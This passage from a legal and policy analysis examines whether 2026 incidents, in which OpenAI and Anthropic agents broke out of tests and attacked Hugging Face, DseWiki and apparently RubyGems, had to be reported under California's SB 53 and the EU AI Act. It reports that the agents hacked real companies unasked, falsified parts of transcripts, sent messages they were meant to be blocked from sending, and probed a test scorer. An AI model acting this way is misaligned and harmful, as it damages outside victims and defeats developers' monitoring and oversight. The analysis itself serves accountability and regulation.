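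This leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena, who wrote in July, divided it into separate conditions and thought that the attack might meet some of them, but that it was far less clear that it met them all:

- On deceptive techniques, they could argue it either way. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test. On the other hand, they may just have used every means available, and at that point nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
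- On the exception for evaluations, they thought the attack arguably remained reportable, because OpenAI had not designed the test to produce this behaviour.
- On increased catastrophic risk, they were the most doubtful. Being able to hack without human help makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. The attack had caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which put it a long way from a disaster on the scale that SB 53 describes.

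Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He did not say which condition it failed to meet, at least as Mission Local quotes him. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the newspaper that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The spokesperson's point is correct but doesn't settle this case. If criminals trick an AI company's employee into giving up a password and steal its payroll records, SB 53 doesn't apply, because no frontier model caused the theft. At Hugging Face, frontier models did the hacking, against their developer's wishes. Cal OES had to check the incident against the conditions of the deception category to know whether it was reportable, and may have done so privately.

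Snow also spoke before all the evidence was available. OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research both came out on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. The spokesperson's statement, which Mission Local published on 9 September, does not mention either report.

### Does the exception for evaluations apply?

Press accounts have made SB 53 look narrower than it is. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialize, omitting deception, which the law also covers. Mission Local included deception but described all reportable incidents as ones "that happen outside of an evaluation". If that were right, nothing that happened during OpenAI's test would have been reportable.

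Only the deception category has an exception for evaluations, and it covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" must mean the conduct just described, deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Researchers might test for this by telling a model that it will be shut down, leaving it a way to disable the monitoring, and seeing whether it does so and lies about it. Without an exception, a developer would risk having to report its own safety research each time a model behaved this way in a test.

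OpenAI's test, by contrast, was meant to measure how well models could find and exploit software flaws in targets that OpenAI had set up. Fooling OpenAI was not part of the test. Some tasks had been made impossible by mistake, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably doesn't apply, and theirs is the better reading. A developer's lawyer could argue that hackers routinely hide their tracks, so a test of hacking with the safeguards switched off might be expected to bring out concealment. The lawyer could add that the exception refers to the "context" of an evaluation, which could cover side effects that the designers did not plan. But on that reading almost any hacking test would qualify, and the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would exclude very little. If legislators had wanted to exempt every evaluation, they could have left those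 words out.

### Do the falsified logs change the answer?

The investigation by METR and Redwood supplied some of the evidence that Arnold and Llerena had lacked in July. Agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, the records a developer must be able to trust to check what its agents did. The agents had also exchanged messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent, which Mission Local describes as secret. These findings make it much harder to argue that the agents openly used whatever tools they had.

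Falsifying a record is still not necessarily the same as deceiving a developer "to subvert" its monitoring. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. If an agent altered its transcript to get a better score, it may have made OpenAI's monitoring less reliable without aiming to. SB 53 does not specify whether the model's aim matters or only the effect. If the aim matters, a company would have to work out what a model was trying to do before it knew whether to file a report, and Arnold and Llerena warn that this is notoriously difficult.

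An interpretation based on effect is more practical, because engineers can establish whether a log was false and whether it misled their monitoring, but may never agree about a model's intentions. It also fits the rest of the law better, since courts must interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings include the aim of helping government respond when frontier models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. However, a company facing a $1 million penalty could fairly object that the law should have been clear about what to report.

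The hardest condition is still that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The case that it did is stronger than Arnold and Llerena could have known in July. About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company that nobody had asked them to attack. The falsified records also support the case, because a developer that cannot trust its logs will be slower to notice and stop a more dangerous attack. On the other hand, the falsified parts were small, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A company could argue that it already knew its models were good at hacking, so the attack demonstrated nothing new.

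Cal OES's conclusion is therefore still defensible, but only on the question of catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations is a weak reason for not reporting the attack, and the evidence of deception has been fairly strong since 26 August. An official who reconsidered the case today could reasonably decide that OpenAI should have reported the attack.

The Anthropic cases are much clearer. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that Claude hid its three break-ins from the company. In the most serious case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and then carried on. When an agent attacks outsiders without deceiving its developer, SB 53 requires a report only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic, even though the agent's honesty does little to help the organisation whose database it entered.

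Even if the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, the report might have contained very little. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the deadline would have been 4 August. SB 53 would have required a date, a reason, a short description and a note about internal use. OpenAI had already told the public more than that in its statements of 21 and 28 July. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would want to know, including how hard it was for the agents to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. SB 53's form includes none of these questions. A report about the agents' behaviour in May or June would have been far more useful, because almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about it.

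The deeper problem, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that a company needs to investigate an event before it can tell whether the event is reportable. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, takes the detailed information that a reporting system is supposed to produce. New York and Illinois have reduced this problem a little by requiring a report once a company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This will help when the facts are uncertain, for example when engineers suspect that an agent has altered its logs but haven't confirmed it. It will help much less when everyone agrees on the facts but disagrees about what "materially increased" means.

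OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### Is anyone complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the 10 August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed the law. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it.

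These remarks are not evidence that any company has broken the law. If the thresholds are so high that nothing has reached them, a company that has never filed a report may be complying fully. But outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that has hidden a reportable incident. The developer decides whether an event qualifies, and if it decides wrongly, Cal OES will usually find out only through the press, a victim or an employee. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand a company's records to check the decision.

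Two summaries due from 1 January 2027 may help show whether companies are complying. Cal OES will summarize incident reports for the first time, and the attorney general will summarize reports from employees covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections. These employees can report their company if they have reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law. If Cal OES has received no incident reports but several employees have told the attorney general about incidents their companies did not report, Bauer-Kahan's suspicion would look well founded. If both summaries are empty, it will be hard to tell whether companies are complying or employees are afraid to speak.

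## What must be reported in the European Union?

California's authority concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report another incident that independent researchers made public in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026). Lawyers, politicians and the European Commission disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers incidents during testing.

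### Two duties to report

The AI Act has two reporting duties because legislators wrote its rules in stages. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, so a system for screening job applicants could face strict rules but a spam filter would not. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how national governments and the European Parliament then added rules for general-purpose models, which can underpin thousands of products.

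Article 55(1)(c) sets the reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, quotes the requirement that providers "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

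This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took place between April and July 2026, when providers already had to report serious incidents but could not yet be fined for failing to do so. Providers have longer to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises them to work out which of their models the rules currently cover and to record their reasoning.

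Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also deals with unsafe products. High-risk systems are those that legislators thought could seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

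Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool built on one of OpenAI's models, and the tool systematically rejects applicants from one ethnic group. Once the postponed rules apply, the company would have to report this to its national authority. OpenAI might also have to report to the AI Office if its model contributed to the discrimination. But if one of OpenAI's own agents broke into another company during a test, no high-risk system would be involved, and only Article 55 could apply.

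### When is an incident serious?

Both duties use the same definition, in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) summarises:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
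- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "leads to" mean that one of these outcomes must have happened. If an agent gets into a power station's control system and an engineer disconnects the agent before it changes anything, the provider has no serious incident to report. The OECD would call this event a hazard.

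The word "indirectly" widens the range of causes, but harm must still occur. In an example from the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, cited by Latham & Watkins, an AI system analyses a medical case incorrectly and a doctor makes a harmful decision based on the analysis. The provider must report this even though the doctor made the final decision. If the doctor spots the mistake in time to prevent harm, the provider does not have to report it.

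Some of the outcomes are defined narrowly. For example, disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a provider could argue that a cyberattack that shut down a port for two days did not count, because the port reopened.

The item on fundamental rights may be the broadest. EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that copied thousands of patients' records might cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. The draft guidance would limit this item too. It counts only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The draft covers high-risk systems, though Latham & Watkins suggests that providers of general-purpose models may use it as a reference.

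The Act does not set a number of victims or a sum of money at which harm becomes serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal study of the rules for high-risk systems, criticises this vagueness and questions whether authorities will judge seriousness consistently. The vagueness does have an advantage over California's $1 billion threshold for property damage, because a $10 million cyberattack could be reportable in the EU, but a provider would have to guess whether the AI Office would consider it serious enough.

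The drafting is also inconsistent, because Article 55 regulates models but the definition refers to "an AI system", which normally means a model together with the software that makes it usable. A lawyer might try to exploit this, but would probably fail in the 2026 cases because OpenAI and Anthropic had connected their models to tools and set them to work as agents, which looks very much like an AI system.

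### What does the Code of Practice add?

The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days and gives little detail on what a report should contain. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice fills these gaps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

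Under the Code, a provider's initial report covers seven points. It gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of the model's role. It also explains what the provider has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. If the provider does not know something yet, it can say so in the report and send it anyway.

Later reports must add a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. This is far more than the "short and plain" description California requires. In the Hugging Face case, such a report could have shown the AI Office how the agents got out and what warning signs OpenAI had seen.

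The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. The table compares the Code's deadlines, as act legal lists them, with those for high-risk systems under Article 73, as Latham & Watkins describe them.

| Outcome | General-purpose models (Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 days |
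| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

For deaths and infrastructure incidents, the Code's deadlines also apply when a provider reasonably suspects that its model was involved. This resembles New York's "reasonable belief" rule, except that in the EU the harm must have occurred, and the provider may be unsure only about whether its model caused it.

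The five-day deadline is the most relevant to the 2026 cases. It covers cyberattacks by a model and theft of the model itself, even if no one is injured, but California's SB 53 covers theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

However, the Act's own list of outcomes does not include cybersecurity breaches. A provider could argue that the Code only sets a timetable, so the five-day deadline applies to a breach only if it also causes a listed harm, such as serious harm to property. On that reading, a theft of model weights that caused no listed harm might not be reportable. The AI Office could reasonably reply that a stolen model is stolen property, and that the Code's drafters are unlikely to have set a separate deadline for breaches that providers could ignore. But a code that companies sign voluntarily cannot add a new kind of incident to the Act, so a court might side with the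 provider.

After the initial report, the provider must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a provider that discovered on 1 March that its agent had attacked a bank would report by 6 March and send an update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 10 April, the final report would be due by 9 June. Under the Code, providers may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. They must keep the records for at least five years.

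The Commission has published a template for these reports, separate from its template for high-risk systems. A standard form should make reports from different companies easier to compare. According to act legal, one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the published version lacks one.

The Code also tries to make companies less afraid to report. Signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks this phrase was written for ambiguous cases. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies can file without conceding anything. The report can still prompt the AI Office to ask further questions, so the phrase may not reassure a cautious lawyer.

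Signatories do not have to report near misses on their own. Hennis, who works for a consultancy, points to three places where the Code still requires providers to take them into account, including when they decide whether their safety framework needs a full reassessment. Near misses also appear in act legal's list of report contents, although Hennis says the Code mentions them only three times. A signatory should therefore already have some record of its near misses, but the AI Office will normally see it only if a serious incident follows or if it asks.

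### What if a provider has not signed?

A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and satisfy the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate. If it does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Without the Code, the provider has no fixed timetable. If it reported a cyberattack after three weeks, the Commission would have to show that this was an undue delay, and would probably point to the Code's five days as the standard other companies meet. The provider might answer that it needed the time to find out what its agents had done. That defence would be stronger in a complicated case like Hugging Face than after an obvious theft.

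The Code is not legally binding, even on companies that sign it. A signatory that reports on the sixth day has broken a commitment, but the Commission would still need to show a breach of the Act before fining it. The main practical effect of signing is that a late report becomes much harder to defend, because the company has already accepted the standard.

### Several agents, and many small harms

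The Commission published its draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the guidance assumes one AI system causes one harmful event. It gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms began reacting to each other and prices rose without anyone agreeing to raise them. No single algorithm had malfunctioned, so it is hard to say which provider should report.

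Fernández Ashman and colleagues also worry about harm that builds up gradually. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack in which state-linked hackers had used Claude by dividing the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. The researchers think such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from many tasks together.

The criticism about gradual harm is the stronger of the two for attacks like this one. The draft already covers indirect causes, so an attack that does serious damage could qualify even if no single step looks dangerous. But the examples Latham & Watkins describe all involve one system and one bad decision, and a company that only checks individual events might never consider their combined effect. On DseWiki, for example, almost any one of the agents' edits would have been trivial, but together they turned someone else's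 website into a message board.

One company ran all 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so it was clear who should report. The guidance would be harder to apply if agents from several companies interacted on the open internet and each company saw only its own part. Better guidance on Article 73 would not settle that case for frontier developers, whose own duty is in Article 55, but the AI Office could draw on it.

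Fernández Ashman and colleagues also objected that the draft gave outsiders and whistleblowers no clear way to report. The AI Office has since opened several channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously. Companies that build products on a provider's model can file a complaint about that provider. Anyone who gives their name can use a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report incidents. The volunteers who found the agents on DseWiki would therefore have had no obvious formal channel, although they could still have written to the AI Office.

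### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report from Hardwareluxx, says experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that lawyers think the exclusion puts testing outside the Act.

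The Commission disagrees. An official told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that a model can come under the Act if it escapes and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico quotes the official as accepting that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, and naming Hugging Face as a case where the model had escaped and affected the market.

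Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, take a position closer to the lawyers'. They argue that the Act "does not apply" to research and testing, which leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments, and have called for legislators to close this gap. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disputed this in La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, saying that the Act can apply from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the European market, for example through a cyberattack.

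The Commission's interpretation makes sense as policy. Legislators excluded testing so that companies could experiment without paperwork, but a company hacked during a test has not agreed to take part in it. The exception for real-world testing also suggests that the exclusion was meant to end where the public might be affected. However, "real-world testing" normally describes a planned trial, such as a delivery robot on a city pavement, rather than an agent that has escaped from a closed network.

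Another difficulty is that the Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI product and places it on the market or puts it into service. If a start-up had trained a very capable model but released nothing, and its agent escaped and attacked a German hospital, the start-up could argue that it was not yet a provider and had no duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers of the other models they sell in Europe, but they could make the same argument about the particular model that escaped.

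Under the Commission's interpretation, the rules begin to apply only when something goes wrong. That is hard to apply to duties that providers must fulfil in advance, because a company cannot go back and assess the risks of a test after its agent has escaped. The interpretation works much better for incident reports, which are always filed after the incident. According to act legal, the Code's commitments on incidents also apply throughout a model's life and not just after release, which gives the Commission a further argument against companies that have signed the Code.

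### Why the next attack might not be reportable

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording supports this view, because the case for a duty to report the attack depended on several facts that could easily have been different.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, took part alongside the unreleased research model. The exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available in the EU at the time, OpenAI could not easily claim the exclusion for it. If the research model had acted alone, whether OpenAI had to report the incident would have depended on the Commission's disputed interpretation. That scenario is plausible because the research model did most of the damage.

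It also matters whether the victim has users in Europe. Developers all over the world use Hugging Face, and the Commission official readily said that the attack had affected the EU market. The agents did not choose Hugging Face for its connection with Europe, and if they had instead broken into a small American firm with no European customers, the attack would not have met the official's test.

It is harder to say which of the Act's four outcomes occurred. Nobody died, no infrastructure was irreversibly disrupted, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights. The remaining outcome is serious harm to property. Whether the theft of Hugging Face's credentials and private code was serious enough is debatable without knowing what it cost the company. But OpenAI had signed the Code, which specifically lists cyberattacks, so it would have struggled to argue that the attack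 was not reportable.

OpenAI probably had to report the attack, mainly because it was selling one of the models and had accepted the Code. The same attack by an unreleased model on a company outside Europe would probably not have to be reported, even though the AI Office would learn just as much from it about what such agents can do.

The duty would also have done little to give an earlier warning. Neither the agents' unauthorised internet access in May nor their takeover of an internal service, discovered on 5 July, clearly led to any of the four outcomes. The EU's deadlines are shorter than New York's for some harms, but they apply only once there is a harm to report.

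### What did companies report in 2026?

Commission officials told reporters on Friday 31 July that OpenAI had informed them of the Hugging Face case, and Anthropic of its own, before the companies made the cases public, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. If the officials meant that OpenAI had told them about that link before announcing it, OpenAI did so within about a day. The Code's five days, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 25 July. Anthropic's public account of its break-ins does not mention telling any authority, so the officials' statement is useful evidence that it did.

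A briefing is not a formal report containing the Code's seven points. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Neither she nor the companies appear to have given the dates, so it is impossible to check whether the reports met the deadlines.

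Anthropic's duty to report is less certain than OpenAI's. Claude broke into live systems and took credentials, which supports a duty. If the database it reached contained personal information, there may also have been a breach of data protection law, though perhaps not on a large enough scale to require a report. But the victims, whom Anthropic has not named, may not be European, and one of the three models was for internal research only. The harmful software package came from Claude Mythos 5, and La Gazette France reports that the US government has tightly restricted the distribution of Mythos abroad, so Anthropic could question whether that model was on the EU market.

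It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. On 7 September Regnier, commenting on the wiki, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, according to ABC Color. That newspaper, Hennis and the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua took him to mean a report about the wiki. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki to the AI Office. In the statement ABC Color quotes, Regnier does not specify which incident the report was about, so he may have meant the Hugging Face incident. If so, the evidence that the EU's duty gets lesser incidents reported is weaker than the early coverage suggested.

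Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to report DseWiki in any case. Nobody was hurt, no infrastructure failed, and filling a little-used wiki with agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property. He suggests that OpenAI might have filed a report anyway because it had just promised to disclose more. Hennis is probably right that no report was required. The best argument against him is that the site was German and that some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in it, as ABC Color reports, but a failed attempt is a near miss under the Act's definition.

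The clearest case of an incident with no official report involves RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share software. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted an official report.

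OpenAI may have had nothing to report under EU rules, although Euractiv wrote in its headline that the company failed to report in line with them. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was probably no reportable incident. Even if the agents attempted a cyberattack, as the researchers claim, an attempt is reportable only if it causes one of the four outcomes, and nobody has described any damage. The AI Office would need OpenAI's own records to find out which account is right, but the Act requires OpenAI to send them only if there has been a serious incident or the Commission demands them. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which is defensible on the Act's wording.

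The Commission seems to want more than the wording guarantees. In early September it warned companies that reporting was "not just a tick-box", a phrase Hennis attributes to Regnier. After judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, it sent both companies requests for information in October and further questions on 6 November. According to a spokesperson's account in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's later questions were about how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and what the companies have changed since. The Commission would not have needed to ask the first two if it had been receiving complete reports.

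In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A wider definition of "serious incident" would help with cases that companies know about and choose not to report, but not with those they haven't noticed.

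In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. On that basis, the Commission could act against the companies without deciding whether the break-ins were serious incidents. Other providers would then still not know what they have to report.

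## What goes unreported during training, testing and internal use?

Companies often use a frontier model internally before they release it. During that time, the model may have more access and fewer safeguards than it will ever have as a product, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let a model read private code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite an internal model's instructions, and could make it do something harmful, either on purpose or through a badly written prompt.

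Outsiders see almost none of this. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants, and with medicine, where drug companies must send regulators their trial plans before testing begins.

Many legal duties also start only at release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to a third party. New York and Illinois define the word almost identically. In the EU, providers that follow the Code of Practice give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. If a model stays in-house, the AI Office mainly receives the company's safety framework, which describes in general terms how the company manages risk.

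The state laws' duty to report incidents covers unreleased models, but very few problems that occur before release meet the definition of a reportable incident. The other duties that might reveal these problems also have gaps.

### How internal use escapes the laws

Kwon and Casper published their study in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and its Code, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators who don't know what to ask about.

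The problem of scope is clearest in the federal bill. It would bar developers from deploying a model unless they comply, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer". A company that kept its model in-house would still have to hand over code and training data on request, but the deployment ban would not affect it if it refused.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many other systems it is connected to, or how much the company relies on its work.

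The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that when a provider builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models doing real work inside a company. If they are right, the AI Office would not have to show that such a model had escaped, although it would have to under the Commission's theory about testing.

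However, Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes code for its company's next product is arguably essential, unlike one that tidies up meeting notes. A model still in training has probably not been put into service, so this argument hardly applies to incidents during training.

Assessments of internal models go out of date because the models can change every day. Customers expect a product to stay much the same between versions, but a company can keep training an in-house model on its own code, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and alters it daily in February. By March the model may have very different abilities. The state laws let the company set its own test for a substantial change,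 and it may have treated each alteration as too small to mention. The EU's Code ties new assessments to changes in what a model can do, but it also leaves providers to judge whether a change is material.

Regulators cannot make up for this by asking questions about a model they don't know exists. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a company's code and data, but they would first have to know the company was training a model large enough to be covered. New York requires large developers to register, so the state will know which companies to ask, though not which models they are running. California has no register. Employees could inform officials, and SB 53 protects some who do, but Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

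For incident reporting, the lack of information matters more than the unclear scope. The duty to report incidents does not include the word "extensively", so a company can't avoid reporting an incident by arguing that only a few staff used the model. But if the company decides an event isn't reportable, hardly anyone outside the company will know it made that decision.

### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

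SB 53 gives California one regular source of information about internal models. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same requirement, but the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. The Illinois General Assembly also gave its state agency a say in the schedule. Cal OES accepts the summaries through the same portal as incident reports, but as a separate type of submission.

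The summaries are confidential. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and they are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES's annual report must cover critical safety incidents but doesn't have to mention the summaries. New York's annual report can include anything the state considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the public there might learn a little more.

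A summary can't replace an incident report, mainly because it is the developer's forecast of whether its internal models could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose a developer wrote in June that its agents were unlikely to escape because they worked on a closed network. Cal OES might believe this unless it also had a report that the agents had got onto the internet in May, which would show that the closed network had already failed.

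Summaries also arrive too slowly to help in an emergency. A developer that reported at the end of each calendar quarter would have sent summaries at the end of June and September 2026. On that schedule, even a candid account of OpenAI's July incidents would have reached Cal OES more than eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began.

The June summary might not have covered the earlier warning signs either, because SB 53 doesn't define "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's copy of the law, lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as if they were distinct. A lawyer could argue that training is development, not use, and so needs no summary. Evaluation is harder to classify. OpenAI's staff were using the models that attacked Hugging Face, but to test what the models could do, not for ordinary work. If "internal use" covers only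 ordinary work, the summaries leave out the stages at which the best-documented break-ins of 2026 happened.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that praised its monitoring while knowing that agents had falsified their logs could be breaking this rule. But Cal OES receives only a summary, without the test results behind it, and Kwon and Casper found no provision in SB 53 or the RAISE Act for independently checking whether a summary is accurate.

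The summaries do have one advantage over incident reports, which describe a failure but not the ordinary operations that led to it. From a good summary, a regulator could learn before anything went wrong that a company had started letting agents work unsupervised for days.

### What could developers disclose?

SB 53 leaves the content of these summaries almost entirely to developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what developers could include in these summaries and in public documents.

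Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. Kwon and Casper use a narrower definition, counting a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. The wider definition is more useful here because companies also rely on their own products for internal work. OpenAI, for example, has said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run.

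Charnock and colleagues group their questions under four headings. These are some examples:

- Capabilities: How far do internal models exceed the public ones in areas such as hacking? What share of the company's internal computing goes to them?
- Usage: Do the models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction? What proportion of changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review?
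- Safety mitigations: Has the company tested whether it can get a model to fool its monitors consistently?
- Governance: Which uses are prohibited, and who has access? Which kinds of worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?

If answering everything is too much, they would start with four topics: how a company plans to respond to worrying behaviour, how internal models differ from public ones, which safety measures are in place, and how much of the training system's code humans review. They propose an update whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Companies would give the public a general account and share the details with regulators or trusted evaluators.

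On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue even though agents were passing messages they should not have been able to send. A regulator that knew how OpenAI planned to respond to such an alert could have asked whether stopping the test was the default and who could decide to continue.

The list has no direct question about what has already gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that disclosing recent incidents, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company, would help outsiders judge how often risks turn into real events. They may have left this out because SB 53 and the EU Code already require incident reports. But those requirements cover so little of what happens before release that a direct question would be worth adding.

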